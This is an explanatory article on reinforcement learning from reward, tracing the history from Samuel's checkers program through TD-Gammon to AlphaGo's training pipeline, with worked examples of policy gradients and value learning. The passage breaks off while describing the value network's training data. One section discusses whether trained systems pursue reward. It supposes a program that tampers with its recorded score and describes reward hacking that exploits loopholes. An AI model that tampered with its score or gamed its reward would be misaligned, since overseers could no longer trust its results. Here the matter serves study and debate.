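# Reinforcement learning from reward signals, its role in AlphaGo, and what success at Go implies about superintelligence

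## Learning from reward, and why Go was a hard test

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by scoring its actions. Each score is a number called a reward, and the system changes so that it earns more reward in future. AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, made the method famous in March 2016 by beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, calls AlphaGo's victories the most prominent example of RL and notes that a form of RL also helped to train the chatbot ChatGPT.

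AlphaGo only played Go, so it was a narrow system, meaning one that is competent only in the task, or small family of tasks, that its training covered. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, defines artificial general intelligence as the intelligence of a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and admits that the term is even vaguer than "artificial intelligence". Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether a program's mastery of one game is evidence that machines will come to exceed people at nearly everything, perhaps soon. Those who think it is cite how general the training method is, while those who doubt it cite how unusually well Go suits that method.

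Researchers have long hoped that games would teach them about more than games. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in quick experiments to learn about biology in general. Plaat, who has written game programs since his student days, shares this hope but warns that when a device does something only a very clever person could do, people tend to assume it would do well at other things too, because a person would.

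### One position on the board

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it by filling the last empty point next to it or, if it belongs to a connected group, next to the group. Captured stones leave the board. Each player tries to secure territory, meaning points that the other side can no longer claim, and the player with the larger total at the end wins. White receives some points in compensation for moving second. In AlphaGo's early matches this was 7.5, and the half point rules out a tie.

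About sixty moves into a game of Go, Black can capture three white stones in a corner or place a stone in the open centre, where it may be worth more later. The agent is whatever chooses the moves, here the program playing Black, and its environment is everything it interacts with, including White. The state, *s*, is the position and whose turn it is. An action, *a*, is a legal move. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, p(a|s). In this position, a policy might assign 0.5 to the capture, 0.3 to the centre move, and 0.2 across the other legal moves.

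*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, sets the reward to zero at every move before the end of the game, and then to +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Capturing the three stones therefore gives Black no reward, and winning by half a point gives the same reward as winning by fifty.

A program that looked only at its immediate reward would have no basis for choosing a move at all. What it needs is a value function, the expected final outcome from a state if play continues under a given policy:

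v^p(s) = E[z | state s, both sides choosing their moves by p]

Here *z* is the final result, +1 or −1, and E stands for the average over all the ways the game might go. If Black would win 70 percent of the games continued from this position, its value for Black is 0.7 × (+1) + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. If the capture leads to a position worth 0.3 and the centre move leads to one worth 0.5, Black should play in the centre.

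Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general definition, for tasks where rewards can arrive at any step. The value of a starting state s₀ under a policy π is the expected sum of all the rewards to come:

V_π(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]

In Go every term except the last is zero, so the sum reduces to the expected result of the game. Sutton and Barto, in the field's standard textbook, describe rewards as primary and values as secondary, since a value is only a prediction of reward. But the agent bases its decisions on values, which are much harder to obtain than the rewards the environment supplies, because the agent has to estimate them repeatedly from experience.

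### What a reward leaves out

The more common way to train a system is supervised learning, in which it learns to reproduce correct answers it is given. For Go, the answers can come from game records, which show the move a strong player chose in each position. If the expert in our example played in the centre, that move is the label for the position, and training shifts the system towards it regardless of what the system would have played.

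Suppose the program learns from reward instead. It makes the capture, the game continues for another ninety moves, and it loses, so its reward is −1. The program can't tell from the −1 whether the capture was the mistake, or what Black should have played. Sutton and Barto call this evaluative feedback, in contrast to the instructive feedback of supervised learning. It indicates how good an action was, but not whether it was the best or worst available. The difficulty is worse in Go because the program gets only one number for a whole game of moves. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, named this the credit-assignment problem in 1961, because the credit for a success must be divided among the many decisions that led to it.

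Evaluative feedback also forces the learner to experiment, since it learns only about actions it has tried. Sutton and Barto tested learners with and without experimentation on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each offering ten actions with unknown average payoffs, over 1,000 choices. A learner that always took the action with the best average so far soon got stuck. It found the truly best action in only about a third of the problems and earned roughly 1 per choice, where about 1.55 was possible. A learner that instead chose at random one time in ten did better in the long run, although its random choices meant that it never took the best action more than 91 percent of the time.

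A reward carries little information, but providing one requires only a way to judge the result, not someone who knows the right answer, as a label does. Sutton and Barto observe that in uncharted territory, where learning would be most useful, nobody can supply examples that are both correct and representative of every situation. In Go, a computer can judge the result instantly by applying a counting rule. Rewards also let a system learn that a move no expert would choose wins more games, which it couldn't learn by only imitating experts.

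AlphaGo stored its policies and its value function mainly in neural networks. A neural network turns input numbers, such as those describing the board, into output numbers by repeatedly multiplying them by adjustable weights, adding up the results and passing each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Training changes these weights, also called parameters, slightly and many times, so that the outputs move closer to the given answers or bring in more reward. Go has far too many positions for a table with one entry each, so the program has to apply what it learned in one position to similar ones.

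### From checkers to a textbook

Sutton and Barto trace the idea of learning from reward to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who wrote in 1911 that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that would make tentative choices at random, cancel them after a "pain" signal and make them permanent after a "pleasure" signal.

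Arthur Samuel of IBM got a version of this working in checkers. He began writing his program in 1949 and published his results ten years later. The program looked ahead through possible moves, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula's coefficients based on what its search found. It practiced partly by playing against itself, and it reached amateur level. According to Sutton and Barto, Samuel was the first to propose and implement a method that uses later estimates to correct earlier ones, an idea that became central to the field.

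Donald Michie's MENACE, from the early 1960s, learned to play tic-tac-toe without a computer. It used one matchbox for each position, filled with beads whose colours stood for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose each move, then after the game added beads to the boxes used or took some away, depending on the result. The beads in a box represent the policy for one state, and the machine learns through changes in their number.

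Researchers then did little work on the subject for most of two decades. Sutton and Barto blame confusion among researchers, many of whom used the language of reward and punishment while building systems that learned from labelled examples. The pair took up the idea again at the University of Massachusetts in late 1979, influenced by Harry Klopf, who thought the field had come to neglect the drive to obtain some result from the environment. They worked out the general framework and many of the basic algorithms in the 1980s. In 1992, the backgammon program TD-Gammon brought the approach wider attention. Sutton and Barto published their textbook in 1998, and ACM gave them the 2024 Turing Award for their work on the approach.

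### Too many games to search

In one sense Go needs no learning at all. Both players see the whole board and no dice are involved, so every position has a definite result under perfect play. Silver and colleagues write this optimal value as v*(s). At the end of the game it is simply the outcome. Anywhere else,

v*(s) = the largest value of −v*(s′), over all positions s′ that one move can reach.

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. A computer could start from finished games and work backwards to the empty board. A research team did something close to this for checkers, which has about 10^18 positions, and proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

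If each position has *b* legal moves and a game lasts *d* moves, there are about b^d sequences to examine. Published estimates for chess are 35 legal moves and 80 turns, which makes roughly 10^123 sequences. For Go, they are 250 legal moves and 150 turns, which makes about 10^360. Many sequences lead to the same position, so there are fewer distinct positions. Plaat estimates 10^170 for Go and 10^47 for chess.

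These numbers don't fully explain why Go was harder for computers than chess. Exhaustive search is impossible in practice for both games, yet computers beat the best chess players nearly twenty years before they beat the best Go players. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions a second. Even if each evaluation had covered a complete game, it would have needed more than 10^107 years to search every possible game of chess.

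Chess was tractable because a program can stop searching after a few moves and estimate who is ahead instead of playing out the rest of the game. Deep Blue typically looked six to eight moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and then applied a scoring function with about 8,000 adjustable parts. This works well in chess because counting each side's pieces already gives a fair idea of who is winning, and considering the available moves and control of the centre improves the estimate. When the balance shifts abruptly, as when a queen is captured, a little more search usually reveals it.

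Nobody found a comparable rule for Go. All stones are alike and strong players capture few of them, so counting material is a poor guide to who is winning. A stone placed early can affect the fight for territory until the end of the game, far past the point where any search has to stop. Deciding whether a group of stones is safe or bound to be captured may itself take a deep search. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that Go would be harder to program than chess because its principles were more qualitative and depended more on judgment. He was right about programs modeled on chess programs. In the late 1990s, strong human players could give them a head start of 25 stones or more and still win.

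### How strong the programs were

Progress came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which largely did without a scoring rule. It grows a tree of possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones, and judges a position by averaging the results of fast simulated games, called rollouts, played from that position to the end. The moves in a rollout are poor, and Silver and colleagues describe the resulting evaluations as frequently inaccurate, but the method lifted Go programs to strong amateur level.

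To say how strong, one needs a scale. Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, rest on results between pairs of players, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins:

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A player rated 230 points above an opponent has a 79 percent chance of winning. That gap is roughly one amateur grade on the Go server whose ranks Silver and colleagues used for comparison. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, so a Go rating of 2,000 cannot be compared with a chess rating of 2,000, and neither measures anything outside its own game.

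Silver and colleagues rated the leading Go programs in a tournament they ran, and anchored the scale to the existing rating of Fan Hui, who was then the European champion. As amateurs improve, they move down the numbered kyu grades to 1 kyu, then up through the amateur dan grades. Professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9.

| Player | Highest rank | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| GnuGo (search methods from before 2006) | 5 kyu | 431 |
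| Fuego | none given | 1,148 |
| Pachi | 2 dan, amateur | 1,298 |
| Zen | 6 dan, amateur | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 6 dan, amateur | 1,929 |
| Fan Hui | 2 dan, professional | 2,908 |

The 979-point rating gap between Crazy Stone and Fan Hui implies that the program would win about one even game in 280. This estimate is rough because Fan Hui played none of these older programs in the tournament. His rating is linked to theirs only through the ten games he played against AlphaGo, which had slower time settings than the games between programs.

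Other results suggest the same, though less strongly. Zen in 2012 and Crazy Stone in 2013 each beat a 9-dan professional with a four-stone head start. In 2014 Crazy Stone played a strong German amateur, Franz-Jozef Dickhut, without a head start, and won the first game but lost the match. Plaat recalls that experts in computer games expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

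## How a reward changes behaviour

A learning rule uses the single result of a game of Go to slightly adjust each of a network's thousands or millions of parameters. Policy-gradient methods change the move probabilities directly. Value-learning methods improve a prediction of who will win, which the program can then use to choose moves that lead to favourable positions.

### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for all the parameters and p_θ(a|s) for the policy they produce. Training should raise the expected result, J(θ). In principle one could list every possible game τ and add up the results, weighting each by the probability of that game:

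J(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) z(τ)

The gradient of J, written ∇J, has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which J rises as that parameter increases. Changing the parameters doesn't alter the result of any particular game, only how likely the game is, so

∇J = Σ ∇P_θ(τ) z(τ)

No computer could work through this sum for Go. Murphy gets around the problem by multiplying and dividing each term by P_θ(τ). Since the gradient of log P is the gradient of P divided by P, this gives

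∇J = Σ P_θ(τ) × [∇P_θ(τ) / P_θ(τ)] × z(τ) = E[z ∇ log P_θ(τ)]

The sum is now an average over games that the program would itself play, and a sample of games is enough to estimate an average. The probability of a game is the product of the probabilities of all its moves. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the opponent's moves drop out because their probabilities don't depend on θ. What remains is

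∇J = E[z × Σ ∇ log p_θ(a|s), over all the program's moves in the game]

The training procedure follows directly. Play a game, note the result, and for every move the program made, apply

θ ← θ + α z ∇ log p_θ(a|s)

where α is the step size, a small positive number. In words, the change is the step size times the outcome times the gradient of the log-probability of the move played. After a win each of those moves becomes more likely in its position, and after a loss less likely.

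Williams named rules of this form REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). He proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward, and that it equals α times the true gradient if all parameters share the step size α. A single update can still point the wrong way. The program needs only the result, not a formula for the reward or a model of how its opponent thinks. AlphaGo used REINFORCE for one stage of its training, after it had learned from human games.

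### An example with three moves

Suppose a policy has just three legal moves to choose from, A, B and C, with one parameter for each. It converts the parameters into probabilities with the softmax formula, which is also the usual last step in a policy network:

p(A) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B + e^θ_C)

With all three parameters at zero, each move has probability 1/3. For this formula, the gradient of log p(A) is 1 − p(A) = 2/3 with respect to A's parameter and −1/3 with respect to each of the other two.

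The program plays A and wins, and the step size is 0.3. A's parameter rises to 0.3 × 1 × 2/3 = 0.2, and those of B and C fall to −0.1. The formula then gives A a probability of about 0.40 and B and C about 0.30 each. If the program had lost, the parameter changes would have had the opposite signs. A's probability would have fallen to about 0.27, and those of B and C would have risen to about 0.36 each.

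Now suppose Black is so far ahead that every move wins. The choice between A, B and C makes no difference, so ideally the policy would not change. But the rule raises the probability of whichever move the program played from 0.33 to 0.40. From this starting point the changes cancel out on average, but over any limited number of games they shift the policy at random.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline, *b*, which is usually the result the program expected from that position:

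θ ← θ + α (z − b) ∇ log p_θ(a|s)

In the position that always wins, *b* is 1, so the multiplier z − b is zero and the policy doesn't change. In general, a result changes the policy only to the extent that it differs from the expected result. The table shows the new probability of move A after one game, for three different expected results.

| Expected result (chance of winning) | After a win | After a loss |
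|---|---|---|
| 0 (50 percent) | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 (70 percent) | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 (95 percent) | 0.34 | 0.22 |

When the program was already likely to win, a win changes its behaviour only slightly, while a loss changes it a lot. Losses are rare in such positions, so the updates are smaller on average. Without a baseline, the average squared size of the multiplier is always 1. With a baseline b, it is 1 − b², which is 0.84 when the program wins 70 percent of the time and 0.19 when it wins 95 percent. Between equal players, the average result over all games is zero, so subtracting one fixed number from every result would achieve nothing. The baseline has to depend on the position, which is one reason to learn a value function.

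The baseline removes noise without changing what the program learns on average. In the example, the program plays A a third of the time, which contributes 2/3 to the gradient for A's parameter. The other two-thirds of the time, it plays something else, which contributes −1/3. These contributions average to zero (1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × (−1/3) = 0), so multiplying them by any constant *b* adds nothing on average. This works as long as *b* doesn't depend on which move the program chose. Williams admitted that his analysis gave no basis for preferring one baseline to another, and reported only a general belief that comparing rewards with expected rewards worked better. Some methods for training language models use the average reward of several answers to the same question as the baseline.

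### Credit for a whole game

In the example, the program makes one choice and learns the result. In a real game of Go, Black makes about 75 moves, and REINFORCE multiplies the gradient for each by the same number. If Black blunders on move 30 and wins only because White blunders on move 40, the update makes Black's blunder more likely.

Only averaging over many games can correct this. Suppose A and B each win half the games from the three-move position, while C is a blunder that wins 40 percent. With the same step size as before and no baseline, a single game moves C's parameter up or down by 0.1 or 0.2. On average, it falls by 0.013 per game. If the probabilities stayed fixed, it would take about 450 games from this position for the accumulated decrease to reach twice the size of a typical random fluctuation. For a subtler mistake that lowers the win rate by one percentage point instead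 of ten, it would take about 45,000 games.

After the opening, a Go program rarely encounters the same position twice, let alone 45,000 times. The method is practical only because a neural network pools evidence across similar positions and a computer can play games against itself very quickly. In tasks that give rewards along the way, the program can ignore rewards that came before a move when it updates that move, because the move can't have affected them. This doesn't help in Go, where the only reward comes at the end.

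### Learning to predict the result

A value function can learn from the same games. The most direct approach is regression, which adjusts a prediction to fit observed outcomes. After each game, and for each position in it, the program applies

w ← w + β (z − v_w(s)) ∇v_w(s)

where *w* stands for the value function's parameters and β for its step size. If the function simply stores one number per position, the gradient is 1 and the prediction moves a fraction β of the way towards the result. With β = 0.1, a prediction of 0.4 rises to 0.46 after a win and falls to 0.26 after a loss. If the program wins 70 percent of games from there, the rises and falls balance, as they should.

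Temporal-difference learning (TD), the idea that Samuel first used in checkers, doesn't wait for the end of the game. It moves each prediction towards the next one:

v(s_t) ← v(s_t) + β (v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t))

All values here are from Black's side, and the last position's value moves towards the actual result *z* instead of the next prediction. Suppose position P leads to Q, the last position, and Black wins. Both values start at 0, and β is 0.5, so each update moves a value halfway to its target. In the first game, P's value stays at 0 because Q's value is still 0, while Q's value moves towards +1 and reaches 0.5. In a second, identical game, P's value moves towards 0.5 and reaches 0.25, and Q's rises to 0.75. The effect of the win has spread back one position per game.

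Regression would have raised P at once, so TD looks slower here. TD does better when some positions are already familiar. Suppose the program has reached Q hundreds of times and has a reliable value of 0.4 for it. A new position, R, leads to Q, and this time Black happens to lose. Regression moves R towards −1 because of one unlucky game. TD moves R towards 0.4, which reflects all the earlier games through Q. But any error in Q's value passes to R. In Murphy's terms, the final result is an unbiased target with high variance, while the next prediction has lower variance but some bias. Many programs use a blend of the two targets.

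Value learning also helps with the credit problem. In an actor-critic method, the "actor" is the policy and the "critic" is a value function that evaluates its moves. The program multiplies each move's gradient by the change in predicted value after that move, instead of by the final result. If Black's blunder lowers the prediction from 0.4 to −0.1, the multiplier is −0.5, and the blunder becomes less likely even if Black goes on to win. Over the moves of both players, these changes add up to the final result minus the opening prediction, so they divide the credit for the game among its moves. How well they divide it depends on how good the critic is.

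### Trying moves that look worse

A learner has to try different moves, and REINFORCE does so by choosing moves at random according to the policy's probabilities. As it learns, its choices become less varied. In the three-move example without a baseline, five wins in a row with A raise its probability from 0.33 to 0.63 and lower those of B and C to 0.19 each, even if all three moves are equally good and the wins were luck. The program then tries B and C less often and takes longer to discover that A is no better.

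A program that learns from rewards has to balance exploration, which means trying actions to learn about them, against exploitation, which means using the action that seems best so far. A common compromise adds a small term to the training objective that favours spread-out probabilities, so that no move's probability falls to almost zero too early. With too much exploration, the program keeps playing moves that are probably bad, and its value function then describes the results of that poorer play.

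There is no general guarantee that a program will get the balance right. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that RL algorithms can settle on an inferior policy without any sign of it. Rawat adds that proofs of convergence to the best policy generally apply only to problems small enough for a table to hold every state. For large neural networks, the evidence has come mostly from experiments. Plaat counts TD-Gammon and AlphaGo among the advances that owed more to experiment and engineering than to theory.

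### TD-Gammon

Backgammon players roll dice and race their pieces in opposite directions around a track. A player who lands on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start. Tesauro (1995) estimated in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that the game has more than 10^20 positions. Each roll has 21 possible combinations, with about 20 legal moves for each, so deep search was as impractical as in Go and strong play required judging positions.

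Before TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built Neurogammon, a program that was trained on expert games by supervised learning and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. For TD-Gammon, he used a neural network that predicted each side's chances of winning from a given position, with separate outputs for wins that count double. The program evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the move that led to the best position. It started with random weights and played both sides.

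After each move the program changed its weights by the TD(λ) rule, which extends the update above:

change in w = β (v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t)) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇v(s_k), over all positions k up to t

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back in the game each correction reaches. At λ = 0, only the latest prediction changes, as in the example with P and Q. At λ = 1, the correction reaches every earlier position at full strength, which is nearly the same as regression on the final result.

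At first the network played backgammon randomly, and its games could take hundreds or even thousands of moves, where competent players need 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit enemy checkers and avoid leaving its own exposed, and it picked up subtler ideas after tens of thousands. In one version of the experiment, the input was only the number of checkers at each location, with no hints about strategy. The best of these networks played 200,000 training games and became about as strong as Neurogammon, a program that had learned from human experts.

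For the versions that challenged champions, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, which encoded concepts such as the strength of a blockade, and later a shallow search. In 1991 version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1, after about 1.5 million training games, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. Matches this short can't show which of two nearly equal players is better, but Robertie also analysed the program's play and judged it extremely close to the best humans. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) later ranked the program, with shallow look-ahead, above the best human players.

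Professional backgammon players also changed their play because of TD-Gammon. For about thirty years, experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rear checkers higher. After Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis, a few leading players tried the split and won tournaments with it, and slotting almost disappeared.

### Why backgammon suited self-play

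Tesauro thought TD-Gammon succeeded partly because of the nature of backgammon. The program always played the move it rated highest, with no deliberate exploration, but the dice still led it into varied positions. In a game without dice, a program that plays itself can keep returning to a narrow set of positions and learn a terrible strategy that works only against itself, as researchers had seen in checkers and Go. Dice also ensure that even random play eventually reaches a result the program can learn from. And because luck makes the chance of winning vary smoothly, a small change in the position usually causes only a small change in its value, which is easier for a network to fit than an abrupt switch from won to lost.

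The network also had an easy start, because a simple weighted sum of the raw inputs, expressing rules such as "exposed checkers are bad", already plays better than a typical human beginner. Tesauro suspected this wouldn't be true of Go, where a stone's value depends on the stones around it.

Pollack and Blair (1998) argued in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* that TD learning was not essential. They started with a similar network whose 3,980 weights were all zero, and trained it with a very crude method. They added random noise to the current champion's weights to make a challenger, then had the two play each other. If the challenger won clearly, for example three games out of four, they moved the champion's weights 5 percent of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won about 40 percent of its games against Pubeval, a benchmark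 program of moderate strength.

They credited self-play and the way backgammon games unfold. As long as the two sides' checkers could still meet, their network's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15 and 85 percent, so the next move could nearly always improve or hurt its chances. Networks trained against a fixed opponent progressed more slowly. They soon had little left to learn from a weak opponent, and they lost to a strong one so often that early improvements barely affected the results. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, which keeps the odds near even.

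Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* by running his own early networks on the same test. One of nearly identical design won almost 56 percent of its games against Pubeval, while the hill-climbing networks typically won 40 percent and at best 45. He estimated the gap at 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, he got 41 percent and found that the weights had stayed so small that the network was doing little more than adding up its inputs. The nature of backgammon may therefore explain why even a crude method learns something, but on this evidence TD learning was needed to find the subtler patterns.

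There were other reasons to suspect that backgammon was a special case. An earlier paper, *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (Pollack and Blair, 1996), observed that no comparable breakthrough had followed, even in other games. Tesauro expected that a game without dice would need another source of randomness, such as varied starting positions or a program that chose its moves by probability. A policy trained with REINFORCE also chooses its moves by probability.

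### Whether a trained system pursues reward

In the formulas above, reward is a term in an update rule, although people often describe a program trained by RL as wanting its reward. A finished policy network takes in a position and returns move probabilities. Reward is not one of its inputs, so deleting the code that computes it would not change how the network plays.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would give up the pizza to get the reward. Turner argues that training does not generally produce such agents, because reward shapes the computations inside a network, and the computations that led the agent to pizza need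 not be about reward.

Suppose a Go program has an extra action that sets the recorded result to +1 whatever happens on the board. If the program never tries this action during training, no win reinforces it, and the finished policy has no particular tendency to use it. If the program does try it, REINFORCE strengthens it like any other action that came before a +1. Whether the program learns to tamper with its score therefore depends on its training history, and doesn't follow from the use of a reward.

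The main reply is that Turner's argument covers too few systems. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. A note on Turner's essay restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, which don't use a model of what the system's actions will lead to. A system that plans does use one, and may search for the actions with the highest predicted reward. If its model included an action that tampers with the score, the system could choose that action without ever having tried it. A planner whose model covers only the rules of Go has no such action available, so for it, seeking reward is the same as seeking to win.

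The harder case is a large network that learns to plan during training, although nobody built it as a planner. Policy-gradient updates strengthen whatever computation preceded a high reward. That computation could aim at the task, or it could predict what the scoring process will accept and aim at that. Turner's argument shows that the second kind isn't inevitable, but the update rule doesn't exclude it. Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, doesn't show which kind a network has learned, because training can strengthen behaviour that exploits a loophole even in a network that has no representation of reward.

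## How AlphaGo was trained: human games first, then self-play

*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes AlphaGo as an assembly of fairly standard pieces, most of them familiar to students in Dean's reinforcement learning class at Cornell. Silver and colleagues trained three large networks. First, a supervised policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players. A copy of it, the RL policy network, then learned from the results of games against earlier versions of itself. Finally, a value network learned to predict who wins when the RL policy network plays both sides.

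The table shows what each of AlphaGo Fan's networks learned from and how long its training took. AlphaGo Fan is the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. GPUs are graphics chips that can carry out many of a network's multiplications at once.

| Network | Training material | Parameter updates | Time on 50 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy network | 28.4 million positions from human games | 340 million, using 16 positions each | about 3 weeks |
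| RL policy network | 1.28 million self-play games | 10,000, using 128 games each | 1 day |
| Value network | over 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game | 50 million, using 32 positions each | 1 week |

The policy-gradient stage took one of the 29 days of training, while learning to predict human moves took three weeks. These times don't include playing the games used to train the value network.

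### Predicting human moves

The human games came from KGS, an online Go server. Silver and colleagues took 160,000 games by strong amateurs and professionals ranked 6 to 9 dan on the server. These games contained 29.4 million positions. The team set aside a million positions for testing and trained on the rest in all eight rotations and reflections, which are equivalent under the rules of Go.

The network received each position as 48 grids of 19 by 19 numbers. Three of the grids marked the player's own stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points. Others showed how recently each stone was played, how many empty points bordered each group, and how many stones a move would capture. Nearly all of this follows directly from the rules, but two grids came from a small tactical search and marked the moves that would succeed in a "ladder", a chase that can run across the whole board.

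The supervised policy network had 13 layers, built from filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, covering 5 by 5 points in the first layer and mostly 3 by 3 after that. The network applied the same filter at every point of the board, so it could recognise a shape learned in one corner anywhere else. The version that played in matches had 192 filters per layer and about 3.9 million weights in total.

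Training raised the probability of the move that the human had played:

σ ← σ + α ∇ log p_σ(a|s)

Here σ stands for the network's parameters and *a* is the human's move. This is the REINFORCE update applied to human moves with every result set to +1, so the network learned from the loser's moves in the same way as from the winner's. But each human game gave it about 184 positions, each with a move to predict, whereas a self-play game gives a single result. Silver and colleagues started with human games because this immediate feedback makes learning fast and efficient.

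The most accurate network predicted 57.0 percent of the human moves in the test positions, compared with the previous record of 44.4 percent. It had 256 filters per layer and averaged its predictions over all eight orientations of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The network used in matches took only 5 milliseconds and predicted 55.4 percent. Speed mattered more than the small gain in accuracy because AlphaGo's search has to evaluate many positions. With the slower network, AlphaGo won only 5 percent of its games against the version with the faster one.

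Accuracy in predicting moves is also only a rough guide to how well a network plays. Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same size on only 12 of the 48 grids, which showed little more than the stones and how recently each had been played. Its accuracy was 54.7 percent, 0.7 points lower than the full version's, but it won only 30 percent of its games against that version when both played without search.

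The team also trained a much simpler policy for rollouts, the fast simulated games that AlphaGo used during its search. Its inputs were the 3-by-3 pattern around a possible move, a diamond of 12 points around the previous move, and a few hand-written features. It was trained on 8 million positions from human games on another server, Tygem. It predicted only 24.2 percent of human moves, but took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. A single processor thread could use it to play about 1,000 complete games per second from an empty board.

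### Playing against earlier versions

The RL policy network started with the same weights as the supervised one. For each update, the program picked an opponent at random from a pool of earlier versions and played 128 games against it. Each side chose its moves at random, weighted by its policy's probabilities, without looking ahead. The program then applied REINFORCE to the games, averaging the changes over all 128. The averaging made the random error in an update about 11 times smaller than with a single game.

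Silver and colleagues ran the training sequence twice. In the first run they had no value network yet, so they set the baseline, or expected result, to zero. In the second run they used the value network from the first run as the baseline, and the policy became slightly stronger.

At first the pool held only the supervised network. The program added a copy of the current network after every 500 updates, ending with about 20 opponents. The pool was meant to stop the network from fitting itself too closely to one opponent. If the latest version defended badly against a certain corner attack, a network trained only against that version could win every game with that attack and learn little else. The next version might learn to stop the attack but lose its defense against an older one, and training could keep cycling through the same weaknesses. Against opponents drawn at random from the pool,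 a trick wins reliably only if it works against many versions.

Self-play needs variety, and in backgammon much of it had come from the dice. AlphaGo got it from changing opponents and from drawing moves at random. But every opponent in the pool descended from the same human-trained network, so training would not correct a weakness that none of them exploited.

After its day of training, the RL policy network won more than 80 percent of its games against the supervised network. Without running any simulations, it also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, rebuilt the pipeline at a Taiwanese university. Their network won 70 percent of its games against Pachi after a single run with no baseline, so the approach also worked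 outside DeepMind.

It is harder to tell how much of the 85 percent win rate came from reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues report that their supervised network reached a rating of 1,517 without search, in a tournament where Pachi was rated 1,298 and ran four times as many simulations as in the 85 percent match. That gap implies the supervised network would already have beaten Pachi in about 78 percent of games. Wu and colleagues write that it had won only 11 percent, which would make the improvement enormous, but Silver and colleagues give that figure for an earlier network, the best before AlphaGo.

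The day of self-play seems to have improved the network's play against Pachi much less than its 80 percent score against the supervised network suggests. The network could have partly learned to beat networks similar to itself. The gap could also be an artifact of comparing different tests, since a rating doesn't predict exactly how two particular programs will fare against each other.

AlphaGo used the supervised policy network, rather the RL policy network, to suggest moves in its matches. The supervised network was the weaker player by itself, but it worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The RL policy network contributed by playing the games that the value network learned from.

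### Predicting the winner

The value network estimated the expected result of a position if the RL policy network played both sides. Ideally it would have estimated the result of perfect play, but nobody can supply examples of that. It was structured much like the policy networks but produced a single number between −1 and +1. It also had one extra input grid showing whether Black or White was to move, which matters because White receives 7.5 points to compensate for moving second.

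Silver and colleagues first tried to train the value network on complete human games from KGS. Its error, measured as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual results, was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on the test positions. The network had overfitted, meaning that it had memorised how particular games ended and had learned much less about judging new positions.

The value network overfitted because the 29 million positions shared only 160,000 game results. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and always have the same result, so a network with millions of weights can reduce its error by recognising the game. The supervised policy network learned from the same positions but overfitted much less, with an accuracy of 60.4 percent in training and 57.0 percent in the test. Recognising the game helped it less because each position had its own correct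 move.

The solution was to take only one position from each game. That required far more games than people had recorded, so the program played over 30 million new ones. For each, it drew a random number, U, between 1 and 450. The supervised policy network chose the first U − 1 moves for both sides, and move U was a random legal move. The RL policy network then played both sides to the end.

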